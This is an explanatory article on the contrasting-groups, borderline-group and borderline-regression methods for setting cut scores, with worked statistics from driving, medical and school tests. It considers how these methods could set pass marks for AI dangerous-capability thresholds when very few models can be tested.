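# Contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods for AI capability thresholds when almost no examinees exist

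## What are the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods, and why apply them to AI?

The contrasting-groups method and the borderline-group method are two ways of choosing a cut score, the test score at or above which an examinee is placed in the higher of two classes, such as pass rather than fail. Someone who knows the examinees judges which are competent, which are not and which are borderline, and the cut score is then derived from those examinees' test scores. American test specialists developed the methods in the 1970s, at first for tests of basic skills. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision. Several have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, and they test new models for that ability, so they need to decide which score means that a model has reached that level.

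Test specialists call the choice of a cut score "standard setting". In the 1996 teaching module *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek counts dozens of methods and divides the main ones into two families. In the test-centred family, a panel of judges reads the questions. The best-known of these methods is the Angoff method, in which each judge estimates the probability that a barely competent examinee would answer each question correctly. The cut score is the sum of those probabilities, averaged over the judges. In the examinee-centred family, which includes the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods, judges decide whether each examinee has the ability in question. Both families rely on judgment, and there is no true cut score for either to find.

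### How the two methods work

Suppose a licensing office has a new driving simulator that scores learners from 0 to 100 on safe driving, and wants to know what score should earn a licence. It also has several hundred learners whose instructors have watched them drive on real roads for weeks.

For the contrasting-groups method, the office first recruits the instructors as judges, since they know how each learner drives and what a licensed driver has to be able to do. The instructors agree on descriptions of "ready to drive alone" and "not ready", then sort their own learners into the two groups, leaving out anyone they have not watched for long enough. The learners take the simulator test, and the office hides the scores from the instructors until the sorting is over, because a judge who has seen a few scores tends to measure everyone else against them. The office then works out what share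 of the learners at each score level belongs to the ready group. It might be almost none at 40 points and almost all at 85. The obvious cut score is the one at which half the learners are ready, say 62, because above that point a learner is more likely ready than not.

The cut will misclassify some learners. An unready learner who scores above it is a false positive, and a ready learner who scores below it is a false negative. Raising the cut reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so an office that worries more about passing unready drivers than failing ready ones will set it above 62.

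In the borderline-group method, the instructors name only the learners whose driving is, in the words of the manual that made the method known, "not quite adequate and yet not really inadequate". The office uses the median of these learners' scores as the cut score, so half of the group would pass. The median works better than the average because it hardly moves when the group includes someone with an extreme score, who probably did not belong there. If the scores cluster, the method is working. If they range over the whole scale, the instructors may have held different standards, judged something the simulator does not measure, or used "borderline" for learners they could not make up their minds about. Medical educators later added a variant, borderline regression, which fits a line through all examinees' scores against examiners' overall grades and uses the line's score at the grade "borderline"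 as the cut score.

### Where they came from, and why reviewers liked them

Both methods go back to *Basic skills assessment* (Zieky and Livingston, 1977), an Educational Testing Service manual for setting standards on one family of tests. *Passing Scores* (Livingston and Zieky, 1982) gave the same advice to anyone who had to choose the passing score on an educational or occupational test. The procedures above follow the long excerpts from *Passing Scores* in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie).

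In 1976 Berk proposed a forerunner of this method, which gave a test to one group of students who had received effective instruction in its content and another group who had not, then chose the score that best separated them. Zieky and Livingston instead grouped people by a judgment of each person's mastery. In her 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, Shepard explained that this was an improvement because teaching does not guarantee mastery, and if it did, nobody would have needed competency tests. Her objection also bears on using a degree in a subject as a stand-in for the ability to do it.

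Reviewers of the period had a practical reason to prefer judgments about people, because judgments about questions kept going wrong. Shepard cites a study in which two question-based methods failed 23% and 46% of the candidates on the same surgery examination. She also quotes testing professionals who had watched expert committees set levels that would have failed more than half of the candidates, although all the candidates had completed accredited programmes and supervised field work. When a panel's cut score fails most of the people whom everyone believes to be competent, the panel is more likely to be mistaken. Question-based methods require judges to guess how an imaginary, barely competent person would answer, whereas teachers and supervisors judge actual students and workers all the time.

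Livingston and Zieky's *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods* (1983) compared the borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods with one question-based method at four schools and with another, the Angoff method, at four others. The question-based methods gave inconsistent cut scores from school to school. The two methods based on people agreed with each other when teachers had put about as many students in the competent group as in the other, and disagreed when the proportions shifted. Livingston and Zieky concluded that passing scores should be set using the scores of actual test takers whenever possible. The study was small, and they had invented two of the methods it compared, but they also reported that their own method depended on group proportions, which makes their conclusion easier to trust.

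Shepard was less enthusiastic. In her view, the picture of two score curves crossing at one point hides how much that point depends on the judges' idea of competence. If strict judges put every doubtful student in the lower group, the cut score rises. For certification she recommended judging the questions and looking at the passing rates, with contrasting groups as the preferred check on the result. She saw no reason to use the borderline-group method, because it is much harder to find enough borderline people than enough people on either side. Practice also favored judging questions. According to Cizek, the Angoff method was still the most widely used of the question-based methods in 1996, even though a report for the National Academy of Education had called it "fundamentally flawed" three years earlier. Judgments about people are often unobtainable, a problem that rarely arises with questions.

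### What the methods rest on

A cut score from either method is only as good as its reference groups, the examinees whose class is known and whose scores determine the cut. Three conditions have to hold.

The groups must be classified using evidence other than the test whose cut score is being set. If the licensing office had sorted its learners by their simulator scores, the method would only reproduce the cutoff the office had used. When the performance itself is the best evidence, as with an essay, Zieky and Perie's excerpts allow judges to read the essay as long as they do not see its score. Cizek adds that the classification deserves as much scrutiny as the test, because people who sort others into "competent" and "not competent" also make mistakes.

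The sorting must also be based on the ability that the test measures. Teachers rating their students' writing may be swayed by handwriting or punctuality, and a driving instructor may be too generous to a learner who is always on time. The judgment must also describe the examinee at the time of the test, since a rating from last spring is weak evidence of the ability of a learner who has practised all summer.

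Finally, the groups must resemble the examinees to whom the cut score will apply. The 1982 manual requires the people chosen at each score level to represent everyone at that level. When New Jersey used the contrasting-groups method on its eleventh-grade mathematics test, the scores of the "competent" and "not competent" students overlapped so much that the resulting cut score passed every examinee. One possible explanation, according to Shepard, is that the weakest students had already dropped out of school, so teachers could only identify as "not competent" students who would have been considered marginal elsewhere.

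### Capability thresholds and the people around them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic, for example, defined a weapons threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of policies that set such thresholds, reports this definition. It found a number in only one of the company's thresholds, the one for AI research. The others were described only in words, so they didn't specify what test score would meet them.

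Testers therefore need a way to turn a threshold written in words into a score. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers explain that testers cannot watch whether an amateur builds a biological weapon with a model's help, but can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Because developers cannot test all the time, they look for a "pass condition" that indicates a model is still some safety margin away from the threshold. This pass condition is a cut score, set deliberately low. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold while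 designing the test, so that nobody has to argue about it after seeing the results.

Developers could have a panel of experts set the threshold, as in the Angoff method. The panel would have to imagine a barely dangerous model and guess how it would do on each question, but no expert knows such models as well as a teacher knows barely passing students. Reference groups would replace the guess with observed scores. The contrasting-groups method also lets its users estimate how often each kind of error will occur, an advantage that Zieky and Perie's excerpts claim for no other method. Here a false positive is a harmless model that triggers costly safeguards, and a false negative is a dangerous model that does not trigger them.

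An uplift study is an experiment that compares how people do on a task with and without an AI model. Among people with no training in the field, those who work without the model, usually with a search engine, are called unaided novices, and those who have the model are called assisted novices. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose an uplift ratio, the assisted score divided by the unaided score. They also want the model tested alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or only passed on its answer. OpenAI has also used "uplift" for the gain from one model version to the next, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

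An expert baseline is the score trained specialists get on the same test as a model. This score depends heavily on who the specialists were, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe them, how they recruited them and how they got them to perform well. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that many thresholds do not specify whether the human in the comparison has AI help.

Some researchers already compare uplift results with a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 527 red teams, groups that play the attacker, in which the result stayed below the threshold overall but slightly exceeded it for radiological weapons. The examinee in such a trial is a person or team working with a model, whereas in most published tests of dangerous ability it is the model alone. The condition about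 resemblance therefore applies here too, because a cut score derived from one kind of examinee may not fit the other.

### Too few examinees

The methods also need many examinees. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 in each class, as a reasonable goal rather than a strict rule. Only a small number of AI models come near the thresholds that worry developers, and many of those are successive versions from the same few companies. Five versions of one model share much of their design and training, so testing them provides less information than testing five unrelated examinees.

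The outside classification is even harder to get for AI models. A driving instructor can watch a learner on the road, but no responsible tester will let an amateur try to make a pathogen with a model's help to find out whether they can succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that researchers must use safe proxy tasks instead, and warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance in the real setting. So most of what anyone knows about a model's danger comes from tests much like the one that needs a cut score. Calling a model dangerous because it scored high on such a test, and then using its result to set the cut score, is circular, like sorting learners by their simulator scores. Hardly any model has been placed in the upper group on other evidence, so testers have plenty of harmless models for the lower group but almost none to contrast them with. New Jersey's teachers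 had the opposite shortage, of students who clearly belonged in the lower group.

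## How is the cut score calculated from the groups?

After the licensing office sorts and tests its learners, it has two lists of scores and needs one cut score. Several calculations can produce one, but they can give different results for the same learners because they rest on different assumptions about how many learners are ready and how much harm it does to pass an unready learner or fail a ready one. Both assumptions are implicit in the most common calculation.

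### The share of ready learners at each score

With enough learners, the office can read off the score at which half of them are ready, without a statistical model. With only a few learners at each score, the share who are ready jumps up and down from one score to the next, so Zieky and Perie recommend smoothing the shares, either by drawing a curve by eye close to the points or by averaging each score's share with those of its two neighbours. Different smoothing techniques can give slightly different cut scores, so it is safer to choose one before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse the office of picking the technique that gave the answer it wanted.

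The cut belongs at the score where half the examinees are competent only if false positives and false negatives do equal harm. Suppose that licensing an unready driver does two units of harm and failing a ready one does one. If 100 learners have the same score and 50 of them are ready, licensing them all does 100 units of harm and failing them all does 50, so the office should fail them. The two choices do equal harm when ready learners outnumber unready ones by two to one, so the cut belongs at the score where 67% are ready. If licensing an unready driver is three times as harmful as failing a ready one, the cut moves to the score where 75% are ready. If a false positive does A units of harm and a false negative does B, the cut belongs at the score where the share of competent examinees is A/(A + B).

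Few people can quantify these harms, so the 1982 manual suggests a thought experiment in which you must pass or fail 100 people as a group. Half of them are qualified at first, and you keep changing that proportion until you cannot decide.

For an AI capability threshold, the higher class is the dangerous models. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as harmful as putting costly safeguards on a harmless one, A/(A + B) is one tenth, and the cut score should be the score at which one model in ten is dangerous.

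### Two normal curves

Most studies outside schools have too few people to work out a share at each score. Medical educators, who often use the contrasting-groups method to set pass marks on simulators, usually fit a normal curve to each group's scores instead. Drawing this symmetrical, bell-shaped curve takes only the group's mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. They then set the cut score where the two curves cross.

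The crossing point is a special case of a more general cut score. Call the lower group's mean L and the higher group's mean H, and suppose both groups have the same standard deviation s. Let p be the share of lower-class examinees among the people who will take the test, and q the share of higher-class examinees. An examinee with score x belongs to the lower class with a probability proportional to p times the height of the lower curve at x, and to the higher class with a probability proportional to q times the height of the higher curve. Passing the examinee risks the cost A, and failing the examinee risks the cost B. The two risks balance where

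A × p × (height of lower curve) = B × q × (height of higher curve).

Now take logarithms. The logarithm of a normal curve's height at x is −(x − mean)²/2s² plus a constant, and the constant is the same for both curves because they have the same spread. So

(x − L)²/2s² − (x − H)²/2s² = ln(Ap/Bq).

The terms in x² cancel, and solving for x gives

cut score = (L + H)/2 + [s²/(H − L)] × ln(Ap/Bq).

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second corrects for how bad each mistake is and how common each class is, and it disappears when Ap equals Bq. Setting the cut score where the two curves cross therefore assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad and the two classes equally common, or that the differences cancel. The sizes of the groups in the study don't change this, because the area under each fitted curve is the same whether it describes ten people or a thousand.

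Suppose the unready learners average 50 on the simulator, the ready ones average 74, and the standard deviation is 12 in both groups. The midpoint is 62, and s²/(H − L) is 144/24, or 6. If a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, the cut rises by 6 × ln 2, to about 66. If instead three quarters of the learners are ready, it falls by 6 × ln 3, to about 55. These adjustments are larger when the test separates the groups less. With means only 8 points apart, s²/(H − L) would be 18, and the same change in shares would move the cut by about 20 points.

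For dangerous AI models, how bad each error is and how many models are dangerous probably move the cut in opposite directions. Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, which lowers the cut, but most models are harmless, which raises it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and there are nine harmless models for each dangerous one, the two effects cancel and the cut is back at the midpoint. Nobody knows either number, so a developer could not justify using the midpoint by pointing to the curves.

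### A colonoscopy test, worked through

Real groups seldom have the same spread. Fotouhi, Mosher and McCloy (1992) list the options in *Examining Operational Measures of Performance and Developing Methods for Determining Competency Levels*, a literature review for the US Air Force. When both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the tester uses the formula above, a linear discriminant function. When the scores are normal but the spreads differ, the terms in x² no longer cancel, and the tester has to solve a quadratic equation. When the scores aren't normal, the tester needs methods that assume no particular shape. They also warn that in practice two score distributions rarely overlap at a single, clear point.

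Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018), in *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*, recalculated the error rates of several medical tests whose pass marks researchers had set this way. In one of these tests, from Nerup and colleagues, an automated tool scored 11 trainees and 10 experienced endoscopists as they performed a colonoscopy on a realistic model of the colon. In the first of two cases, the trainees averaged 93.1 (standard deviation 73.4) and the experienced group averaged 459.7 (standard deviation 147.5).

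With equal costs and shares, the curves cross where

(x − 93.1)²/(2 × 73.4²) − (x − 459.7)²/(2 × 147.5²) = ln(147.5/73.4).

The right-hand side, 0.698, appears because the wider curve is also lower, so the constants in the two logarithms now differ. The equation has two solutions, 235 and −290. The second exists because the experienced group's wider curve is above the trainees' curve again below that score, which would make anyone scoring −300 more likely to be an expert than a trainee. The tester discards −290 and sets the cut at 235.

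The expected error rates come from the same curves. A score of 235 is 1.93 standard deviations above the trainees' mean, which gives a false-positive rate of 2.7%, and 1.52 standard deviations below the experienced group's mean, which gives a false-negative rate of 6.4%. Nerup's team observed that one of the 11 trainees passed (9.1%) and none of the experienced endoscopists failed. The expected rates correspond to 0.3 of a trainee and 0.6 of an expert, so the observed rates could not match them exactly in groups of ten or eleven people. Jørgensen and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of rates. They acknowledge that the calculated rates come from the same few people and so don't solve the problem of a small sample. The cut score of 235 is uncertain for the same reason.

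Adding ln(Ap/Bq) to the right-hand side restores the costs and shares. Only the first row of the table comes from the published analysis. The other rows use the same means and standard deviations with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut score | Trainees who pass | Experienced who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, equal shares | 235 | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| False positive twice as costly | 253 | 1.5% | 8.1% |
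| Nine trainees for every experienced examinee | 289 | 0.4% | 12.4% |
| Nine experienced examinees for every trainee | 166 | 16.2% | 2.3% |

So the cut can move by more than 120 points even if no one's score changes. Nerup's groups were nearly equal in size because the team recruited them that way, and their sizes are therefore not evidence of the mix of people who would later take the test.

The equal-spread formula ignores the difference between the groups' standard deviations (73.4 and 147.5) and would have put the cut at the midpoint between their means, 276. On the fitted curves, that cut would fail 10.7% of the experienced endoscopists instead of 6.4%. The curves also assume that scores are normally distributed. A normal curve with the trainees' mean and standard deviation has about a tenth of its area below zero, so if the scoring tool cannot give negative scores, the curve is wrong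 at that end.

In the second case the experienced group did much worse than in the first, and its scores varied widely, with a mean of 106.9 and a standard deviation of 102.5. The trainees had a mean of 41.4 and a standard deviation of 35.5. The curves still cross, at 93, but at that cut score 44.6% of experienced endoscopists would be expected to fail, and seven of the ten did. Any two groups with different means will yield a cut score, so the calculation alone doesn't reveal a problem. Whether the cut score is worth using depends on the error rates, which here suggest that something was wrong with the test or the grouping.

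### Logistic regression

A tester can skip the two curves and model the share of competent examinees directly. Logistic regression does this by assuming that the logarithm of the odds of being competent rises in a straight line with the score:

ln(competent/not competent) = c + d × score.

The computer finds the values of c and d that best fit the examinees' classes. If the two kinds of error are equally serious, the cut is −c/d, where the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even. If they are not, the cut is (ln(A/B) − c)/d, the score at which the share of competent examinees is A/(A + B).

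This assumption is weaker than assuming two normal curves. If both groups are normal with equal spread, it holds with d equal to (H − L)/s², and the cut is the same as the one from the formula above. In the driving example d is 1/6, so every six extra points multiply the odds of being ready by about 2.7.

Fitting two curves doesn't take the group sizes into account, but logistic regression builds them into c. If the office sorts 300 ready learners and 100 unready ones, the regression gives a cut of about 55. If future applicants will be evenly split, the right cut is 62, and the office has to correct the regression's cut by adding (1/d) times the logarithm of the ratio of the future p/q to the sample p/q. Testers who recruit as many of each group as they can find will often need this correction, and it is easy to forget because the regression runs without it.

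New Hampshire used logistic regression to set cut scores for a school assessment programme that at its largest covered about 10,000 students in 13 districts (Evans, 2023, *Applying a Contrasting Groups Standard Setting Methodology*). At the end of each year, teachers matched every student to one of four written descriptions of achievement. Each student's score was the average of their classroom assessments that year. Because each district graded on its own scale, the programme ran a separate regression for every district, grade, subject and boundary between levels. The cut was the score at which a student had a 50% chance of being placed at or above the higher of the two levels.

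Teachers were reluctant to use the lowest level, because people in some schools thought it reflected poorly on the teacher. Moving doubtful students out of the bottom group raises the share of students classified above the boundary at every score, which lowers the cut score. The grouping was also only partly independent of the scores, because teachers based it partly on the same classroom work that had produced them. The regression could put the districts' scores on a common scale, but it could not test whether the classroom work measured the right thing.

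In small rural districts, with five to ten students in a grade, the regression often failed to produce an answer. This can happen when the groups do not overlap. If every ready learner outscores every unready one, a steeper line always fits better, so the best slope is infinite and any score in the gap works equally well as the cut. When the regression failed, the programme used fixed rules, such as taking the midpoint between the cuts on either side.

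### Using the borderline examinees

Using the median (middle score) of a borderline group as the cut score requires no curve fitting and no share or cost as an input. But the cut score then depends entirely on who is in the group.

Definitions of the borderline group vary a little. Kane's guide for bar examiners, *Conducting Examinee-Centered Standard-Setting Studies Based on Standards of Practice* (2002), describes borderline candidates as people whose performance just meets the standard, while the 1982 manual placed them between adequate and inadequate. Under Kane's definition, a cut score at the median oddly fails half of a group who all meet the standard in the judges' opinion. An office could use a lower percentile to avoid this, or a higher one if it worried more about passing unready drivers. But the method includes no count of how many examinees would be misclassified on each side,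 so it gives no way to work out how far to move the cut score.

A 1983 study by Mills of second-grade tests in Louisiana illustrates how a borderline group can include the wrong examinees. Before a trial run of the tests, teachers marked each child as someone they expected to pass, someone they expected to fail, or someone whose result they could not predict. The children in the last category formed the borderline group. According to the annotated bibliography by Fotouhi and colleagues, the borderline-group method gave the highest cut scores of the three methods in the study, and Mills suspected that the group included clearly able and clearly weak children whom the teacher did not know well, such as recent arrivals. Elsewhere in the review, they write that Mills found no difference between the methods, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Using the group's median score protects against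 a few stray scores, but not against many.

Because the borderline group is small, borderline regression, the variant from medical education, uses data from every examinee. An examiner watches each examinee and records a detailed score, usually from a checklist, and one overall grade, for example 1 for a clear fail, 2 for borderline, 3 for a pass and 4 for a good pass. The tester then fits a straight line, score = a + b × grade, by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the line and the actual scores. The cut score is the line's value at the borderline grade. If the line for the driving test were 34 + 14 × grade, the cut score would be 34 + 14 × 2 = 62.

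This assumes that the step from fail to borderline is worth as many points as the step from pass to good pass. If the true relationship is not linear, examinees at the top of the scale, who have nothing to do with the pass mark, will raise or lower the cut. But the line has a value at the borderline grade even if no examinee received it, so the method is attractive when a group is missing.

The cut also depends, less obviously, on who takes the test. A least-squares line passes through the point given by the average grade and the average score, so the cut equals the average score plus b times the difference (borderline grade minus average grade). Random error in the examiners' grades flattens the line and moves the cut towards the average score. Suppose the learners in the example above have an average grade of 3 and an average score of 76. If grading error halves the slope from 14 to 7,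 the cut rises from 62 to 69. Unreliable grading therefore sets the pass mark too high for a strong class and too low for a weak one.

The methods can give similar cut scores when the groups are reasonable. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by de Montbrun and colleagues in which contrasting groups, borderline group and borderline regression gave similar pass marks for surgical trainees doing practical tasks.

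### The comparison in eight schools

Livingston and Zieky ran their 1983 comparison with the Basic Skills Assessment tests in reading and mathematics, for which they had written their original manual. Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998) report in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* that each of eight middle schools had two groups of three to five judges, one for each subject. Each group set cut scores by the borderline-group method, the contrasting-groups method and either the Angoff method or, at half of the schools, Nedelsky's method. In Nedelsky's method, a judge crosses out the answers to each multiple-choice question that a borderline student would recognise as wrong. The student is assumed to guess among the rest, so a question with three answers left adds a third of a point to the cut score.

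The formula for two normal curves explains why the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods agreed when masters, the students whom teachers judged competent, were about as numerous as non-masters, and disagreed when the ratio changed. When the groups are the same size and both kinds of misclassification are weighted equally, the correction term is zero. The contrasting-groups cut is then the midpoint between the two groups' means, which is roughly where borderline students should score. With three masters for every non-master, the contrasting-groups cut drops, but the median score of the borderline group doesn't depend on that ratio and stays the same. In the driving example, the contrasting-groups cut would be 55 and the borderline-group cut would be 62.

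Either cut can be justified. The lower cut makes fewer total errors among those learners, because a learner with a middling score in a mostly ready population is probably ready. The higher cut holds every population to the same standard. A certifying body will usually prefer the higher cut, since few people would accept that an applicant's chance of a licence should depend on how good the other applicants are. A developer deciding where to spend on safeguards might prefer the lower cut, but the cut score would then fall as the proportion of dangerous models grew, even though the threshold had not changed.

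Livingston and Zieky also found higher passing scores at schools with abler students. In the contrasting-groups method, the larger share of masters at such schools should by itself lower the cut score. If the pattern held for that method too, the most likely reason is that teachers used to able students expected more before they called anyone competent. A demanding teacher raises both L and H, which the formula takes as given.

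The Nedelsky and Angoff cuts varied too much from school to school to have any steady relationship with the other two. With at most five judges per group, one unusually strict or lenient judge could shift a school's result, and these question-based methods use no student scores that could offset that judge's effect. Earlier studies summarised by Fotouhi and colleagues were also inconsistent. Koffler's 1980 study found neither agreement nor any pattern of disagreement between Nedelsky's method and contrasting groups. In a study of the Kansas competency tests, the Nedelsky cuts were the lowest, the contrasting-groups cuts were the next lowest, and the Angoff cuts were higher than both. The contrasting-groups cuts also misclassified the fewest students, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the method chooses its cut to separate the groups as cleanly as possible.

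Bontempo and colleagues pooled more than ninety comparisons from ten studies, including the eight-school one, and compared each method with the Angoff method. When they assumed that each method had one true difference from Angoff, the borderline-group method gave significantly higher cut scores and Nedelsky's gave significantly lower ones. When they let the difference vary from study to study, which fitted the scattered results better, neither difference was significant. Cut scores varied at least as much within a method as between methods. Ten studies with overlapping data cannot prove that the methods agree, and Bontempo and colleagues say their analysis had little statistical power. Still, a tester who changes the judges or the groups should expect the cut score to move about as much as it would with a change of formula.

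## How small can the groups be?

Nerup's colonoscopy cut of 235 came from the scores of 21 people. Another 21 people of the same ability would have given a different cut. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a figure calculated from a sample and the figure a very large sample would give. For a group's mean, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people.

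### How far one cut score could move

The ten experienced endoscopists had a standard deviation of 147.5, so the standard error of their mean is 147.5/√10, or 46.6 points. The cut score, where the two groups' curves cross, would be 222 if their true mean were one standard error lower and 248 if it were one standard error higher. The trainees' mean has a standard error of only 22.1, but shifting it by that amount moves the cut slightly more, to 219 or 251, because their curve is narrower and falls steeply near the crossing point.

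The standard deviations are estimates too. Changing the trainees' standard deviation by one standard error (about 16 points) moves the cut by about 17, and changing the experienced group's by one standard error (about 35) moves it by about 9. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives the cut a standard error of about 28 points. A 95% range, two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 180 to 290. On the fitted curves, 11.8% of trainees would pass at 180, and 12.5% of experienced endoscopists would fail at 290. With 100 people in each group, the number Zieky and Perie suggest, the standard error would still be about 9.

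When the two groups have the same standard deviation s, and costs and shares balance, the cut is the midpoint between the means and its standard error is simple:

standard error of cut = (s/2) × √(1/m + 1/n),

where m and n are the numbers of people in the two groups. In the driving example, where s is 12, ten learners in each group give a standard error of 2.7 points. With 300 unready learners and only three ready ones it is 3.5, and it stays at 3.5 if the office finds 3,000 unready learners. Three more ready learners would bring it down to 2.5. So the smaller group determines the precision, and a tester with many harmless AI models and very few dangerous ones gains almost nothing by testing more harmless ones.

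### Error rates from ten people

A group of ten also gives a poor estimate of how many examinees a cut will misclassify. Jørgensen and colleagues compared observed error rates with those from the fitted curves for 13 sets of scores, with 6 to 26 people in each group. The two rates differed by more than five percentage points in 11 of the 26 comparisons.

The largest difference between observed and fitted pass rates for novices came from a virtual-reality test of hip-fracture surgery, with ten novices and ten experts. The cut was 58, and no novice reached it. The novices averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 32, so on the fitted normal curve 19.1% of novices would pass. These results are compatible, because if 19.1% of all novices would pass, a group of ten would still include no passes about 12% of the time. At the usual 95% level, zero passes out of ten only rules out true rates above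 about 26%. But 19.1% isn't necessarily right, because a normal curve this wide puts about a sixth of novices below zero.

Jørgensen and colleagues also highlight a virtual-reality colonoscopy test in which one of 15 trainees passed and one of ten experienced endoscopists failed, although both rates should have been 0.0% according to the fitted curves. They attribute the discrepancy to outliers, but the published figures cannot all be right. The trainees' mean was 7.2, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the cut score was 15.5, so the trainee who passed scored at least 7.5 standard deviations above the mean. In a group of 15, no score can be more than 3.6 standard deviations from the group's mean. The figures given as standard deviations may be standard errors, which are smaller. With groups this small, anyone reusing a published cut score should ask for the individual scores.

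### Shrinking an examination from 300 candidates to 15

Medical schools have studied small groups most thoroughly in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of short stations, each with a task such as examining a knee or taking a patient's history. At each station an examiner fills in a checklist and gives an overall grade, and borderline regression uses both. The pass mark for the whole examination is the sum or average of the stations' pass marks.

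Wood, Humphrey-Murto and Norman (2006) used confidence intervals to compare the precision of pass marks set from borderline candidates alone with those set from all candidates, in an OSCE with ten stations and 59 candidates. Homer, Pell and colleagues summarise the result in *Quantifying error in OSCE standard setting for varying cohort sizes* (2016). Borderline regression, which uses all candidates, gave a station's pass mark a standard error of about 2% of the marks, about half a percentage point less than a modified borderline-group method. This narrows the 95% range only slightly, from about five points either way to about four.

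Homer and colleagues studied how the error grows as the number of candidates falls, using four OSCEs from two medical schools, each with between 272 and 327 students. To simulate an exam with 15 candidates, they drew 15 students at random with replacement, keeping all of each student's marks and grades, and calculated the pass marks by borderline regression. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the standard deviation of the resulting pass marks as the standard error. This method, called bootstrapping, does not assume that scores are normally distributed.

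The table gives the standard errors as percentages, first for the whole examination's pass mark and then for an average single station.

| Exam | Students | Stations | Whole exam, all students | Whole exam, 50 | Whole exam, 15 | One station, all students | One station, 50 | One station, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 275 | 21 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 1.47 | 3.49 | 6.82 |
| B | 282 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.08 | 2.58 | 4.93 |
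| C | 272 | 18 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.69 | 1.21 | 2.84 | 5.57 |
| D | 327 | 17 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 2.84 | 5.22 |

The error is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of candidates, so cutting the number of candidates to a quarter about doubles the error. At 15 candidates, the error is slightly larger than this rule would give.

With 15 candidates, the pass mark for a whole examination looks fairly steady, but only because errors at about 20 stations partly cancel out. At a single station, the 95% range extends 10 to 14 points either way. An AI test with one long task is more like a single station than a whole examination.

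Homer and colleagues consider the error unacceptable at 50 candidates or fewer, where the standard error of the overall pass mark reaches about 1%. They chose that limit by comparing the standard error with the uncertainty in an individual student's score, which is about 2 to 3%. Other examiners could reasonably choose a different limit. Estimates of the error also vary. Homer and colleagues cite two 2003 analyses, each of a 16-station examination with 86 candidates, that estimated the standard error at 1.3% and 0.6%.

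The simulated small examinations differ from real ones. Fifteen students drawn from a year of 300 come from the whole range of ability in that year, whereas 15 candidates for a specialist qualification are probably more alike, which makes it harder to fit a line. On the other hand, a large school needs many examiners at each station, and their disagreements add error that a small school with one examiner per station avoids. Homer and colleagues also analysed candidates who had all met the same examiners, and from this they estimate that their results overstate the error for small schools by about 20%.

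### What makes the regression fail

In *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) then looked at real examinations, most with fewer than 50 candidates. They checked whether examiners had used enough of the grading scale and how well the line fitted at each station. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in checklist scores associated with the examiners' grades, and treated values below about 0.4 as a warning.

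The largest set of data came from the UK examination for doctors who qualified abroad, which ran 198 times between 2016 and 2018 with 18 stations and usually 30 to 35 candidates. The regression fitted poorly at about 5% of the stations. It worked at 57 of 66 stations in second-round examinations for medical students who had done badly in the first round, with 15 to 55 candidates each time. It also worked at 56 of 64 stations in examinations for trainee physician associates, with 23 to 26 candidates. The standard error of the overall pass mark in the physician associate examinations was about 1%, lower than the 2016 simulations would suggest.

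Homer and colleagues conclude that borderline regression is usually defensible in small groups if candidates vary enough in ability. The examination for overseas doctors probably did best because about a quarter of its candidates fail a typical station, so examiners grade weak performances as well as strong ones.

A good fit does not guarantee a precise cut. The overseas doctors' examination reuses its stations, so its results show how much a station's cut varies between sittings. The median standard deviation was 5.6%, which Homer and colleagues call broadly stable. By the square-root rule, the 2016 results imply a standard error of about 3.3 to 4.5% for one station with 30 candidates. The comparison is rough because the examinations differ, but some excess is expected, since bootstrapping varies only the candidates and the examiners also change between real sittings.

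When the regression failed, it was usually because the candidates' results varied too little. At one knee-examination station, the examiner gave 22 candidates only two of the five possible grades, and R² was 0.14. At another station, where a patient had a urinary problem, almost everyone did well on both the checklist and the overall grade, and R² was 0.10. The median R² across that station's 22 sittings was 0.70, so its design was probably sound. The sitting with the R² of 0.10 produced the highest cut of the 22, even though the examiner was apparently generous. As in the driving example, the flat regression line pulled the cut towards the average score, which was high.

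In the worst case, an examination with 15 candidates, the fitted line at one station predicted a score below zero for a failing student. The organisers ignored the new pass marks at all 12 stations, including the 11 where the fit was good, and used older ones set when a full year of students took the same stations. Homer and colleagues recommend reusing older pass marks as the standard fallback. This requires a large group to have already taken the same test, which rules it out for a new test of a dangerous ability.

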